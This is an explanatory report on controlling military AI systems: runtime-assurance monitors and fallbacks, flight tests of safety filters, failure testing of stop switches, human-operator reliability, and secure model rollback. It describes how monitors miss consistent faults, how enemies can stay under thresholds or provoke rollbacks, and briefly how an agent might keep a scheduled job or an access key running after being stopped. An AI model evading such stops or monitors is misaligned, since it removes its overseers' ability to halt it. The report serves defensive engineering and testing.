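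Hobbs and colleagues note that engineers who have verified the monitor and the fallback do not have to repeat the work when they replace the main controller, and that the verification gets no harder as that controller grows more complex. This matters for armed forces that change their models every few weeks. An army could put a new steering model on its drones every month and keep the same verified fallback. Hobbs and colleagues caution that somebody still needs a reasonable level of confidence in the main controller. If a drone's steering model keeps triggering the fallback, the drone will not crash, but it will make no progress on its mission.

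### When to hand over

Taking over only after the machine breaks a limit is too late. Hobbs and her colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour, which has not hit anything yet but can no longer brake in time. The decision module therefore has to work out what the fallback could still achieve.

Call the system's current position and motion x. Its safe set contains every state from which the fallback, if it took over now, would keep the system within its limits from then on. Let h(x) be the margin, meaning the closest that the system would come to a limit during that recovery. The switching rule is then:

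the AI keeps control while h(x) > ε

the fallback takes control when h(x) ≤ ε

The small buffer ε allows for sensor errors and for the time the switch takes. Suppose an uncrewed lorry drives towards a wall at 20 metres a second and its brakes can slow it by 5 metres a second every second. It needs v²/2a = 400/10 = 40 metres to stop. If the brakes take half a second to respond, the lorry covers another 10 metres, so ε is 10 metres and the fallback has to take over 50 metres from the wall. At half the speed the lorry needs 10 metres to stop, and with the same buffer the AI could stay in control until 20 metres from the wall.

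An aircraft can't stop, so its monitor repeatedly simulates the recovery manoeuvre from wherever the aircraft is. Engineers make each simulation end in a state that the fallback can hold indefinitely, such as a level circle in empty airspace. They can also work out before the flight which states the fallback can safely recover from. Yang, Islam and colleagues do this with barrier certificates, which are mathematical proofs that the system cannot cross a given boundary while the fallback is in control. The software then only has to check where the system is at each time step. This saves computing power on board, but the proofs become very hard to find for a complicated aircraft. Simulation works better for complicated aircraft, although its predictions get less accurate the further ahead they run.

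The rule depends on the fallback working. According to *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (2026), existing methods for designing fallbacks guarantee that the system will eventually recover, but not by when. The paper offers a method that guarantees recovery by a deadline. Damage is a problem more specific to military use. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha warn in *RSimplex* that a physical failure can change how a machine moves, so a fallback designed for the intact machine may no longer work. For example, a drone with a hole in its wing may be unable to make the turn its monitor relies on.

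Control then has to return to the AI. If the decision module returns it as soon as the margin recovers, the AI may head straight for the limit again, so that the two controllers alternate rapidly. Engineers call this chatter, and it wears out actuators. A latched design keeps the fallback in control until the system meets a separate condition, which may include a human reset. Auto GCAS holds its manoeuvre until the aircraft is clear of the ground. For a learned model that may be faulty, a latch with a human reset seems wiser than an automatic return, provided the aircraft can safely wait for the human.

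### Two cases in fighter aircraft

Auto GCAS, which has been on F-16s since the autumn of 2014, is the mature example of an automatic monitor. It compares the aircraft's projected recovery path with a stored map of the terrain, plus a buffer. Its only manoeuvre is to roll to wings level and pull up at 5 g. Its designers' first requirement was to do no harm, their second was not to interfere with the pilot, and their third was to prevent collisions.

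The ranking makes sense because the system could itself cause a crash. If its navigation failed, it might roll the jet upside down and pull it into the ground, so it does not act when a subsystem it depends on has failed. It also stays inactive during landing and aerial refuelling. Pilots can interrupt a recovery, choose a smaller buffer for low flying, or turn the system off, and Hobbs and colleagues report that the off switch made pilots trust it more.

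Engineers set the timing of the automatic recovery by experiment. In a 1995 study, pilots flew at the ground at various speeds and angles and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable continuing. The designers concluded that a recovery should begin less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment, because an alert pilot would already have pulled up by then. The system should therefore almost never take over from an alert pilot.

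Auto GCAS takes over completely. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a gentler design in September 2024 on the X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16 that serves as a test aircraft for autonomy software. Their software mixes two commands:

command sent = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × fallback's command

The weight λ is e^(−βh) while the margin h is positive, and 1 otherwise. The constant β sets how late the fallback takes over. If β is 1, the fallback has about 5% of the control at a margin of 3, half at 0.7, and all at zero. The fallback was a level turn of up to 180 degrees.

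An AI can fly the VISTA, but a human pilot flew these tests and deliberately tried to break the limits. Over five flights from Edwards Air Force Base, the team completed 14 test points. In the altitude test, the pilot tried to climb above 22,700 feet and then descend below 18,700, and the software prevented both. In another test, the pilot tried for about 25 seconds to roll the jet across a geofence, a boundary on the map, but the software kept it flying parallel to the boundary. The same method had earlier stopped a quadcopter travelling at more than 100 kilometres an hour before it reached a geofence.

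Singletary and his colleagues claim complete success on the test points, and the aircraft did stay inside its altitude limits and its geofence. But the measured g-force exceeded its limit by fractions of a g, because the real controls respond in a more complicated way than they do in the equations. Near the altitude limits, the jet bobbed up and down as the weight λ fluctuated. In some tests it also lost speed rapidly, which the software was not designed to prevent. These are small faults for a first trial on a full-size aeroplane, but the excess g-force shows that a mathematical guarantee for a simplified aircraft may not fully hold for a real one.

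The flights are encouraging for AI pilots too, because the mathematics does not depend on who sends the commands, but they did not test an AI pilot. A learned controller can push against a limit for hours in ways no human would try, and it may find a gap in the simplified equations. Singletary also runs 3Laws, which turns this research into products, so a repeat by people with no stake in the result would be useful.

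### Four checks on a learned model

Both flight monitors compare the aircraft's position and motion with numerical limits, without examining the controller they overrule. Nobody can write a numerical limit for mistaking an ambulance for a lorry, so a monitor for the invented fleet's recogniser has to assess the recogniser itself. The guidebook suggests four questions for doing this.

A monitor can check whether the system is in a state that was rare or unknown during training. Engineers can record the height, camera angle and time of day for every training image and count how many fall into each combination. If only a dozen images came from below 100 metres at dusk, the monitor should treat the recogniser's output as unreliable in those conditions. This check needs little computation and doesn't use the image the recogniser is analysing.

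A monitor can check whether an input is unlike anything in the training and test data. A recogniser turns each image into a long list of numbers before it chooses a label, and similar images give similar lists. The monitor can measure how far a new image's list is from the nearest ones in the training set. Snow would probably increase this distance. Engineers have to choose a threshold, such as the distance that 98% of sound test images stay within, which would also flag the other 2%.

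A monitor can check whether the AI's output is outside the range seen in training. For a steering model, this could be a sharper turn than any it made in training. Across a fleet, the monitor could check how often an output occurs. If a recogniser used to find a missile launcher in one frame out of 5,000 and now finds one in every tenth frame, either it is faulty or there are far more launchers in the area.

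A monitor can check whether a tiny change in the input would change the model's output, usually by comparing the output for an image with the outputs for slightly altered copies. It might make 20 copies, each a little brighter or shifted by a few pixels, and raise an alarm if the label flips from "lorry" to "launcher" in several of them. The model must then run 21 times instead of once, and a small drone may not have the battery or cooling for that.

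All four checks detect unfamiliar or unstable behaviour, so they can miss a mistake that the model makes consistently in familiar conditions. Suppose the people who labelled version 8's training images marked ambulances as army lorries. On a clear day, at a normal height, version 8 would repeat the mistake, and none of the checks would raise an alarm. An enemy who knows the thresholds can also try to stay within them.

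These monitors also lose much of the advantage that Simplex offered for updates. Auto GCAS can keep its limits when an air force changes its flight software, because the terrain is the same. But when the training data change, so does what counts as "unlike the training data", so engineers have to recalculate the thresholds and test them again with every retraining.

### Most alarms are false

Suppose that 1 input in 1,000 is faulty, in the sense that the recogniser will get it badly wrong. The monitor catches 95% of the faulty inputs and wrongly flags 2% of the sound ones. Those figures sound good. Out of 100,000 inputs, the result is:

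| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty inputs | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Sound inputs | 1,998 | 97,902 | 99,900 |
| Total | 2,093 | 97,907 | 100,000 |

Only 95 of the 2,093 alarms, or about 4.5%, are real. Sound inputs are so much more common than faulty ones that false alarms on 2% of them far outnumber the real alarms, even though the monitor catches nearly all of the faults.

If each of the fleet's 24,000 nominations an hour counts as one input, the monitors will raise about 500 alarms an hour, or one every seven seconds, and roughly one bad nomination an hour will still get through. Each drone will have an alarm about every 24 minutes. If an alarm switches off the drone's recogniser until an analyst has spent five minutes checking and resetting it, about 35 of the 200 drones will be without a working recogniser at any moment, even with enough analysts to handle every alarm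 immediately. Because those recognisers are off, the alarms would fall to about 415 an hour, but handling them would still keep about 35 analysts constantly busy.

Those analysts would soon learn that most alarms are false. An analyst who dismissed every alarm unread would be right more than 95% of the time, but would let through every fault the monitor had caught. In a psychological study of Auto GCAS that Hobbs and colleagues cite, a pilot said that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn the system off. They would then lose its protection in a real dive.

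Even a monitor that caught every fault, with the same 2% false-alarm rate, would raise the share of alarms that are real only to about 4.8%. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall below 0.1%. Developers may have an incentive to reduce missed faults rather than false alarms. The guidebook gives the example of a chemical weapons detector whose makers are rewarded for catching attacks. Training then penalises missed attacks so heavily that false alarms may make the detector unusable.

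The monitor could reduce false alarms by waiting for two alarms in a row before it acts. If false alarms were independent, two together would occur on only 0.04% of sound pairs, and about 69% of double alarms would be real, provided that each fault lasted long enough to appear twice. The real improvement would be smaller because the same cause can trigger repeated false alarms. For example, a lorry with an odd paint scheme that looks strange in one frame will look strange in the next. Waiting for the second alarm could also add a delay of a second or two, which would be acceptable for a drone nominating targets for analysts but not for a jet in a dive.

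Engineers can learn a monitor's error rate in advance. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) describes a monitor that warns test pilots of trouble ahead. Its alarm threshold is set by conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses results from earlier examples, in this case simulated flights. Because these simulations are run beforehand, the monitor doesn't need to run any in the air, which helps on a small computer. The error rate holds only if real flights resemble the simulated ones, and in war an enemy will try to make them differ.

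### Why targets and text are harder than flight

A false alarm in flight control usually causes a few seconds of the wrong manoeuvre. The fallback performs one or two simple actions that are nearly always safe, such as levelling the wings and climbing, and separate instruments show whether they worked. Target recognition has no equivalent fallback or check. No instrument on the drone measures whether a vehicle is an ambulance, and if engineers had a simple, dependable program for identifying one, they would use it instead of the learned model.

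The fleet could fall back on an older, cruder recogniser, but its mistakes may be just as dangerous. It could fall back on people, but they cannot look at 24,000 nominations an hour. Or it could send no nominations, which would protect anyone who might have been hit by mistake but endanger troops under fire from a launcher that nobody reported. Which option is safe depends on the battle, and a decision module cannot measure that.

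For weapons, the natural fallback is to hold fire. *Code, Command, and Conflict* (Mishra, Pandey and colleagues, 2025) describes warning systems that look for civilians passing through an area and for the symbols on humanitarian sites, and can pause an engagement when they detect a risk. Pausing is a sensible default for a planned strike on a bridge, which can be carried out later, but a poor one for a ship's missile defence, where a false stop does far more harm, as the earlier comparison of expected losses showed.

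Language models are even harder to monitor, because nobody can list all the safe sentences. If a model summarises 300 intelligence reports and leaves out the one about a minefield, the summary will contain no forbidden words and may look normal on all four of the guidebook's checks. A second language model could compare the summary with the reports, but it may make the same omission if it learned from similar text. The fallback would be to have a person read all 300 reports, but the staff wanted the model to do that work.

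Engineers can still use a monitor to limit what these systems do, even when they can't judge what the systems conclude. A weapon's onboard computer can block its release within 500 metres of a listed hospital, however the recogniser classifies the target. A program outside an agent can block it from deleting files or sending orders, and pass the request to an officer. These limits work like a flight floor, because somebody can write them down and a simple program can check them. They won't catch a lorry wrongly labelled as a launcher on an empty road, or a minefield missing from a briefing.

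## Testing whether a system can be stopped

In its guidebook on AI-enabled systems, the U.S. Department of Defense asks test teams to assess the means of disengaging or deactivating a system as part of their test strategy. To do that, a team has to break the system on purpose and see whether it stops.

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), a companion manual for machines that act without continuous human control, calls this failure path testing. Testers feed the software invalid inputs, cut or slow its network, crash it or exhaust its memory. They then check that it fails in a controlled way and records what happened. For the invented fleet of reconnaissance drones, with the heartbeat limits suggested earlier, the plan might include these tests:

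| What the testers do | What counts as a pass |
|---|---|
| Make the recognisers mark parked lorries as missile launchers | Every connected drone stops sending nominations within 60 seconds of the first false one |
| Switch off the ground transmitter during a flight | Each recogniser goes off five minutes after the last heartbeat, and the drone leaves for its meeting point after 20 |
| Jam the link so that only one heartbeat gets through every four minutes, and send a stop order in a gap | Each recogniser goes off within five minutes of the order |
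| Freeze the recogniser's software | The switch downstream still discards nominations |
| Restart a drone's computer after a stop | The recogniser stays off |
| Replay an old stop order, then send a genuine one to a drone whose clock is wrong | The drone ignores the first, and the commander's screen lists it as still running after the second |

The jamming test checks for an easy design mistake. A drone that receives one heartbeat every four minutes never reaches its five-minute limit, so if the ground station sends the stop order only once, during a gap in reception, the drone flies on with its recogniser running. One fix is for the station to cut off heartbeats to any drone it has ordered to stop.

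Because the testers caused the fault, they know exactly when it began, which investigators of a real accident often don't. They can record the time of each step in the delay calculation if the clocks on the drones and on the ground agree. They should report the slowest stops as well as the average. If nine stops take 40 seconds and one takes four minutes, the average is only 60 seconds, even though the four-minute stop failed.

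Testers also need evidence from a source other than the drone that it is in the safe state. A drone may report that its recogniser is off while its radio is still sending nominations, so somebody should record the radio traffic.

The Department of Defense's guidebook on autonomous systems recommends automating failure tests where possible and repeating them after code changes. Not every update needs the full test plan. If version 8 of the recogniser changes only the weights, and the switch has its own processor, the results of the replay test should still hold. The fault-detection test has to start again, because version 8 may fail in ways that version 7 did not. If the switch shares a processor with the recogniser, a larger model could also slow the stop. Reducing the testing that each update requires is a practical reason to keep the stop path separate.

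### Testing the monitor and its fallback

Runtime assurance gives testers more parts to check. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's guidebook, they need to verify that the monitor recognises in real time when the model is undependable, that control passes to the fallback and back quickly and reliably, and that the fallback performs the mission adequately when the monitor activates it. They also need to verify that the parts do not produce harmful behaviour together and that the whole arrangement works within the platform's limits on power and cooling.

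A test of whether a monitor detects faults must use faults that its designers have not seen. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, has a similar requirement for testing the models themselves. Testers must keep an independent dataset that shares no examples with the training data and withhold it from the developers. It would make sense to withhold the list of injected faults from the monitor's designers too.

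Choosing the faults is harder than it would be for an aircraft engine. An engine usually gets worse gradually as conditions approach its limits, so engineers can test a few points and estimate the results in between. The guidebook on AI-enabled systems warns that this method makes learned models look more predictable than they are, because their failures can be scattered among conditions where they otherwise work well. It recommends searching for failures by using each result to choose the next test. If the recogniser has low confidence in identifying a lorry at dusk, the testers might try a lower sun, then a wet road, then a different camera angle.

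Small delays in switching can matter a great deal. In the earlier example, an uncrewed lorry travelling at 20 metres a second handed control to its fallback 50 metres from a wall, leaving half a second for the brakes to respond. If the response takes a full second, the lorry covers 20 metres before it begins to slow and hits the wall at 10 metres a second. The same lorry would pass a test on an open road that recorded only whether it stopped.

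Testers should try the fallback in the conditions that will trigger it. Suppose a drone's fallback is a simple program that makes it hover. The program may work perfectly on a calm day, but if gusts cause the steering model to fail, the program will mostly have to work in gusts. Its average performance over all weather is therefore a poor guide to how well it will work when needed.

The repair for the jamming fault shows how rules that work when tested alone can interact badly. When the ground station stops sending heartbeats to a drone, the recogniser switches off within five minutes, as intended. But after 20 minutes without heartbeats, the drone also leaves for its meeting point, even though the commander wanted it to stay and film. The fleet needs separate signals for the recogniser and the flight, and testers would discover this only by running the stop test for more than 20 minutes.

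### The arithmetic of proof

A switch that has worked 20 times out of 20 may still be fairly unreliable. If R is the probability that a stop works, and the tests are independent, the probability of n successes in a row is Rⁿ. A tester who wants confidence C that the reliability is at least R needs enough successes that a worse switch would have had little chance of producing them:

Rⁿ ≤ 1 − C, so n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

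At 95% confidence, with no failures allowed, the formula gives these numbers:

| Reliability to be shown | Successful tests needed |
|---|---|
| 90% | 29 |
| 95% | 59 |
| 99% | 299 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 |

Twenty successes out of 20 show only that the reliability is at least about 86%. The army may need far more. If each drone's stop works 99% of the time and the failures are independent, an order to stop all 200 drones will leave two running on average, and all 200 will stop only 13% of the time. At 99.9%, all 200 will stop 82% of the time.

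If a live test takes 20 minutes, 299 tests take about 100 hours and 2,995 take almost 1,000. A month has only about 730 hours, so a fleet that receives a new recogniser every month could not finish the longer series before the next one arrived if it ran one test at a time.

Sending one order to all 200 drones would be much quicker, but it wouldn't give 200 independent tests, because the drones share a command post, a signing key and a software version. If the key expires the next day, all 200 will reject the order. A team can use mass tests to find broken receivers, but it has to vary the shared parts separately.

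The result also applies only to the conditions of the test. A series of 299 successful stops in clear weather with a strong signal doesn't show that the switch works 99% of the time under jamming. To show 99% separately in five conditions, the army would need 299 successes in each, or 1,495 in total.

A good switch can easily fail the demonstration too. One that works 99.5% of the time has only a 22% chance of getting through 299 tests without a failure. The testers can plan to allow one failure, which raises the number of tests to 473, but they can't fairly make that choice after a failure has happened. If engineers repair the switch partway through, the earlier successes are evidence about a different design.

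### What missile ranges demand

The Range Commanders Council's *Flight Termination Systems Commonality Standard* (RCC 319, 2025) is a useful comparison. The council represents American test ranges, whose safety officers decide which vehicles need a system for ending their flight. The standard requires any such system to have a predicted reliability of at least 0.999 at 95% confidence.

Proving that by repetition would take 2,995 successful terminations, which the ranges do not require. The Range Commanders Council treats the requirement as met if the system complies with the standard, which combines design rules with tests of the components and of the complete system before flight. The reliability figure therefore comes largely from engineering rules and experience rather than from a long series of trials.

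The ranges can require such high reliability because termination systems are redundant. If a system has two independent chains, each 97% reliable, both will fail together 0.09% of the time (0.03 × 0.03), so the pair is 99.91% reliable. Testers then need only 99 successes to show that a chain is 97% reliable. But if a single cause, such as a fire in a shared cable duct, disables both chains 1% of the time, the pair can't be more than 99% reliable, however good each chain is. The standard therefore forbids any single point of failure that could stop the system from working, with narrow exceptions for parts such as antennas. It generally calls for separate power sources, cables and connectors, and physical distance between duplicate parts. The termination system must also keep working when other systems on the vehicle fail.

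Some of this would be easy to apply to the invented fleet. The standard requires fail-safe circuits that let testers inject failures, both in components and in the assembled system. An army could build the same test access into a drone. Fitting a second receiver to a cheap aircraft would be harder.

Other parts of the arrangement depend on having a test range. A vehicle that flies itself must have a dedicated termination link, and if it loses that link it must stay inside an area the range has set aside as hazardous. An army at war has no such area. The range's safety staff also control the termination system, and the team whose missile is flying can't activate it without their approval. But a battlefield commander has to weigh the mission against the need to stop, often with no independent observer.

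RCC 319 also addresses a simpler problem. A safety officer can see on a tracking display that a missile is leaving its corridor, but an operator gets no such warning when a recogniser labels ambulances as lorries.

### What simulation can replace

Simulation is the obvious way to address the numbers above, because testers can run thousands of simulated stops in a night. They can also run tests that would be reckless with real aircraft, such as cutting the link to 50 drones at once over a town. Under the Department of Defense's operational-testing manual, simulation should help testers examine rare and dangerous conditions and explore failures safely. The manual treats simulation as a complement to live data and requires testers to verify and validate the simulation for its purpose.

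That requirement matters because 2,995 simulated successes prove only that the simulated switch is reliable. If the real drone's timer stops counting when its processor overheats, and the simulated timer doesn't, another million runs won't reveal the fault. Simulation is good for exploring combinations of known problems, but it can't reveal a loose connector or an interaction that nobody put into the model.

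Testers can reduce the gap by running real equipment in a simulated environment. They might put a drone's actual computer and radio on a bench, feed it recorded video and artificial position data, and cut the signal at thousands of different moments. RCC 319 has a similar requirement for autonomous termination systems, which determine when to end a flight without a human command. These systems must accept simulated tracking data in their final flight configuration, so that testers can check the real decision-making equipment without sending a missile off course.

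For the invented fleet, the army could sensibly use simulation to find the worst cases, repeat them on a bench with real electronics, and then fly a smaller number of cases, chosen partly at random. If the flight results differ from the simulation, the team should distrust the simulated results until it knows why. Runtime assurance makes the flights safer, because a fallback can recover the test aircraft when an experiment goes wrong.

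### The operator as part of the switch

Equipment tests usually begin when somebody presses the button, so they don't measure whether the duty officer would notice a fault and act on it. If the equipment works 99.9% of the time but the officer notices and acts on only 90% of faults, the officer and equipment together will stop a faulty system about 90% of the time.

A 2003 accident shows how human control of a weapon can fail. On 23 March, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot surface-to-air missile battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission, killing both crew members. The system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the Tornado had not answered the battery's electronic request for identification. The British board of inquiry found that the battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire.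 Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, but had paid little attention to recognising false alarms. Much of the battery's communications equipment had not arrived, so the crew lacked a full picture of the aircraft around them.

Ten days later a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, so any changes the Army had made after the first loss were not enough to prevent a second.

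The Patriot operators who shot down the Tornado and killed its crew had a working switch and could have held fire, but they had little time, little outside information and a screen showing that they were under attack. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who studied Patriot crews for the US Army, has argued that people are poor at supervising a machine that seldom needs them, and that crews need much deeper training to do it. His argument is a strong reason to test human operators before counting their veto as a safeguard.

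The U.S. Department of Defense's guidebook lists several things to measure. Trust calibration is how closely a person's trust matches the system's real reliability. Automation bias is a tendency to accept the system's output despite contradictory evidence, and algorithm aversion is a tendency to reject the output even when it is sound. Testers can also measure stress and workload with established methods.

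In a hypothetical trial, two duty officers each see ten faults and 100 periods of normal operation. The first officer stops the recognisers in nine of the ten faults, but also in 30 of the normal periods. The second stops them in five of the faults and in only one normal period. If testers counted only the faults, they would rank the first officer far higher, although the fleet would often lose its recognisers unnecessarily on that officer's watch. Testers should also ask why each officer stopped the system. The guidebook warns that good outcomes alone are not enough evidence, because a decision made for a bad reason can still turn out well.

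An officer who knows that a test is under way will expect a fault. To measure ordinary attention, testers have to introduce a fault unannounced in the sixth hour of a dull shift. They should do this during an exercise, so that no false launcher can end up on a real target list. They should time the whole decision, including any call the officer makes to a superior before stopping the fleet.

The calculation for equipment doesn't fully apply to people. Thirty officers who face ten faults each do not provide 300 independent tests, since an officer who misunderstands the screen may fail all ten. People also learn from each trial, so the tenth fault is easier than the first. The army would do better to test many officers a few times each, and to report the worst officers' results as well as the average.

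Changes to equipment and rules can help people stop a system more reliably. A screen that shows the recogniser's recent error rate lets the officer compare it with the alarm. A rule that lets the officer stop the fleet without permission shortens the decision. Neither would have given the Patriot crew much more than the minute they had. For decisions that short, an army has to decide in advance whether the machine should fire or hold fire when nobody is sure.

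### What the operational-testing manual requires

The Department of Defense's manual, as issued on 9 December 2024, requires testers to collect data on how well users can predict and interpret the system's actions, including when it leaves the conditions in which it should perform well. Testers must also examine whether users can recognise unexpected behaviour and react to it. The department's ethical principles, including governability, also inform the result of the formal evaluation.

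Testing has to continue after fielding. The programme manager must write a maintenance plan that includes criteria for triggering new operational tests, and the test plan must explain how changes in performance relate to earlier tests. Testers must also support the monitoring and governance of fielded systems. The manual's examples are automated systems that raise an alert or disengage the AI, and the ability to return to an earlier version or a safer mode.

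The examples are welcome, but the wording is loose enough that a programme with no automatic disengagement could argue that it had supported monitoring in some other way. The manual also sets no minimum reliability or maximum delay for a stop. An army that wanted a clear standard for the invented fleet would have to write its own, such as a stop within 60 seconds on 99% of occasions, shown at 95% confidence both with and without jamming.

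The manual does not cover generative AI or reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, though the department intends to update it when test methods mature. The guidebook on autonomous systems excludes decision aids that do not act physically. Neither document therefore covers a language model that drafts target briefings.

To test whether a language-model agent can be stopped, a test team could let it schedule a job for an hour later, stop it, and check after the hour whether the job ran. The team could also deliberately leave one of the agent's access keys active, to see whether the staff who revoke the keys notice that one is missing from their list.

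## Returning a fielded model to an earlier version

Once a commander has stopped a faulty image-recognition model, analysts have to search the footage by eye until they get a working one. The quickest fix is usually to reinstall the last version that worked. Armed forces have published little about how they do this, and the best public engineering work on it comes from cars, cloud services and small connected devices.

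### What has to go back together

Restoring the weights alone can leave a fleet worse off than before. Suppose version 7 of the invented fleet's recogniser reported a missile launcher whenever its confidence passed 0.6, and found 90 launchers out of 100. Version 8 gives higher scores, so engineers raised the threshold to 0.8. If they restore version 7's weights but leave the threshold at 0.8, the recogniser may find only 55, and analysts will trust it because it carries the name of a version that passed its tests.

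Every other part of the release bundle can cause similar trouble:

| Part left at version 8 | What can go wrong with version 7's weights |
|---|---|
| Code | The new code shrinks each image, so lorries look smaller than any that version 7 learned from |
| Settings | The camera switches to infrared at dusk, which version 7 has never seen |
| Thresholds | Version 7 recognises launchers but does not report them |
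| Prompts | A language model receives instructions that engineers wrote for its successor |
| Data versions | The list of vehicle types has entries that version 7 does not know |

The whole bundle therefore has to be updated or rolled back as a unit. Foundries.io, which sells update software for connected devices, describes this rule in *Update Rollback*. Each numbered release specifies the exact versions of the operating-system files and applications, and if either fails to install, both return to the previous version.

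Returning to an earlier version is harder when several computers share a bundle of files, as when a drone runs its recogniser on one processor and its camera on another. Uptane, an open security design for updating the computers in cars, does not guarantee that either all the computers install such a bundle or none do, because a single broken processor can leave the installation incomplete. For vehicles with enough spare storage, its guidance suggests a "two-phase commit". One computer checks whether the others have the new files ready and orders the switch only if all of them confirm.

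Stored data can also prevent a rollback. *Ensuring rollback safety during deployments*, from Amazon's cloud-computing business AWS, reports that the most common reason its engineers found for being unable to roll back was a change in the format for storing or exchanging data. If version 8 compresses its files, version 7 has no code to decompress them. On the drones, this could make days of stored nominations unreadable just when investigators need them. Engineers can avoid the problem by spreading the change over two releases. The first can read both formats but still writes the old one. The second writes the new format, and engineers send it out only when every drone has the first, so that they can always go back one release.

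### The steps of a rollback

The army should choose the trigger in advance, because staff under pressure can argue for hours about whether a recogniser is bad enough to replace. For the invented fleet, the trigger might be three ambulances marked as launchers in one day. Some triggers can be automatic. SWUpdate, a program for updating small devices, works with a bootloader, the software that starts the device. The bootloader counts its attempts to start a new version and returns to the old one after a set number. This catches a version that crashes, but not a recogniser that starts normally and then mistakes ambulances for launchers.

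The rollback then needs authorisation. It puts a recogniser back into service, so the earlier rule that two officers must sign should apply. The officers also need to know which faults version 7 had, because the rollback will bring those faults back.

The next decision is which version to restore. AWS's *Implement automatic rollbacks for failed deployments* recommends restoring the last successful version and comparing everything that changed between it and the current one, including the software libraries. For a recogniser, the choice also depends on the surroundings. If version 7 passed its tests in summer and it is now snowing, someone should check how it performed in snow before calling it known-good.

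Each drone checks the signatures on the order and the bundle. It also computes the bundle's hash, a short number that changes if anyone alters a file, and compares it with the one in the signed order. It then installs the bundle on a spare partition, a separate area of storage, and leaves the current software untouched on the main partition so that the drone can still start if the power fails during installation.

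A spare partition saves even more time if it still holds version 7 from before the last update. Suppose a bundle is 2 gigabytes and the 150 connected drones share a radio link of 50 megabits a second. Sending a separate copy to each drone would take more than 13 hours, whereas an order to restart from the spare partition fits in one short message. Uptane allows "delta" updates, which contain only the parts that differ from the installed version. However, retraining usually changes nearly all of a model's weights, so the saving may be small.

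The old copy disappears when version 9 overwrites it. A third storage area for a recovery copy would solve this but use some memory. *Mutable Code/Data Recovery*, from the American chip maker Microchip, describes such a copy. Engineers keep it apart from the running software, and only authorised people should be able to restore it. It can be a limited version that does little except fetch a full one. A drone running it might fly and film without a recogniser.

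After the restart, a test should confirm that the drone behaves like version 7. A matching hash shows that the right files are there, but it would not reveal a wrong camera setting. Engineers can store 500 reference images with the outputs version 7 produced when it passed its tests. If the restored version produces different outputs, something in the bundle is missing. The images should enter the software at the same point as the camera's own pictures, so that the test also covers the code that prepares them. Briefly pointing the camera at a known object on the ground can check the camera itself.

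A few drones should return to service before the rest. Uptane's guidance recommends trying new software on reserved vehicles first, and the same caution suits old software in new conditions. But a short trial on a few drones catches only gross failures. Five drones make 600 nominations in an hour. If 5% of version 7's nominations were false in the past, analysts should expect about 30 false ones, and chance alone will often move that number by five or more. A rise to 6% would add only six, which chance could easily explain. Over ten hours and 6,000 checked nominations, the same rise would add 60 to an expected 300, which is too many to attribute to chance.

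Finally, the commander needs a list of the software version each drone is running. Under the Uptane standard, each computer in a car reports its installed version in a manifest. A similar list for the fleet might show 143 drones on version 7, five that failed to install it and remain switched off, two that came back from the workshop with version 6, and 50 out of contact. Without the list, the officers would probably assume that all 150 connected drones had installed version 7.

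Most of this is quicker for a language model on an army's own servers. Engineers can keep the old version running on a second set of machines and send users' requests back to it. Microsoft calls this falling back, as distinct from rolling back. If a company runs the model, the old version is available only until the company retires it.

### Why update systems refuse old versions

In a rollback attack, an attacker who can't forge a signature reinstalls an old version that has a known flaw. The device accepts it because the manufacturer's signature is genuine. The *Security Version Number (SVN) Anti-Rollback Specification* from CHIPS Alliance, an open-source hardware group, counters this with fuses in the chip. When the device accepts a release with a higher security number, it permanently records that number by burning a fuse, and then rejects any release with a lower one.

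Rolling back a target-recognition model can restore a weakness that an enemy knows how to exploit, even if the code has no flaw. Suppose an enemy has learned that version 7 cannot detect launchers under a certain kind of net. The enemy might not have to break into the update system to bring that version back. It could park decoys that make version 8 look faulty and wait for the army to order the rollback.

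Defences against rollback attacks, in which an attacker reinstalls an old version, also get in the way of legitimate recovery. MITRE, a non-profit organisation that does research for the US government, describes this conflict in its guidance on embedded devices. If a device revokes the old version as soon as the new one works, attackers have no chance to reinstall it, but users cannot return to it if the new version turns out to have errors. *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines*, from the US standards institute NIST, covers protecting a device's built-in software against unauthorised changes, detecting them, and recovering rapidly and securely. PSA Certified, a security scheme for connected devices, resolves the conflict in principle by allowing rollback for recovery, but only with authorisation.

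One way to keep rollback available is to delay revoking the old version. In MITRE's "update on command" design, the device can return to the old version until a management service sends a secure message that the new one has no identified faults. The army might send that message after version 8 has flown for two weeks. Until then, an attacker with access to the drone could also reinstall version 7, so this method works only if version 7 is still safe to run.

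Another approach is to count security fixes separately from versions. Nordic Semiconductor's *Rollback protection in TF-M secure boot* describes a counter that developers raise only when a release fixes a security flaw. If version 8 only recognises more kinds of lorry, the counter stays the same and the drone accepts either version 7 or version 8. If version 8 also fixes a security flaw in the radio software, the counter goes up and the drone rejects version 7. An army using this scheme would have to decide whether a model's failure to detect launchers under a camouflage net counts as a security flaw. It probably should, once there is evidence that the enemy knows about it.

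In an emergency, the army may still need to return to version 7 even though version 8 has a higher counter. MITRE notes that a vendor can repackage the old software under a new version number, so that version 7 returns as version 9 and the drone treats it as an ordinary update. The method is simple, but it brings back the hole in the radio. The logs must also record that version 9 is really version 7, or investigators will later compare the wrong versions.

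Uptane's preferred rollback method leaves the old software unchanged and issues new signed metadata for it. A car installs software only if the records from two servers match. The Image repository holds all approved software, and its owners sign the metadata with offline keys, kept on machines with no network connection. The Director repository specifies which version each vehicle gets. Suppose a drone using this scheme runs version 8, which has a release counter of 8, and the latest signed list of software is number 41. The drone will reject any list numbered below 41 and any software with a counter below 8. To permit a return to version 7, which has a counter of 7, the key holders issue list 42, which raises that counter to 8. The Director then instructs the drones to install version 7.

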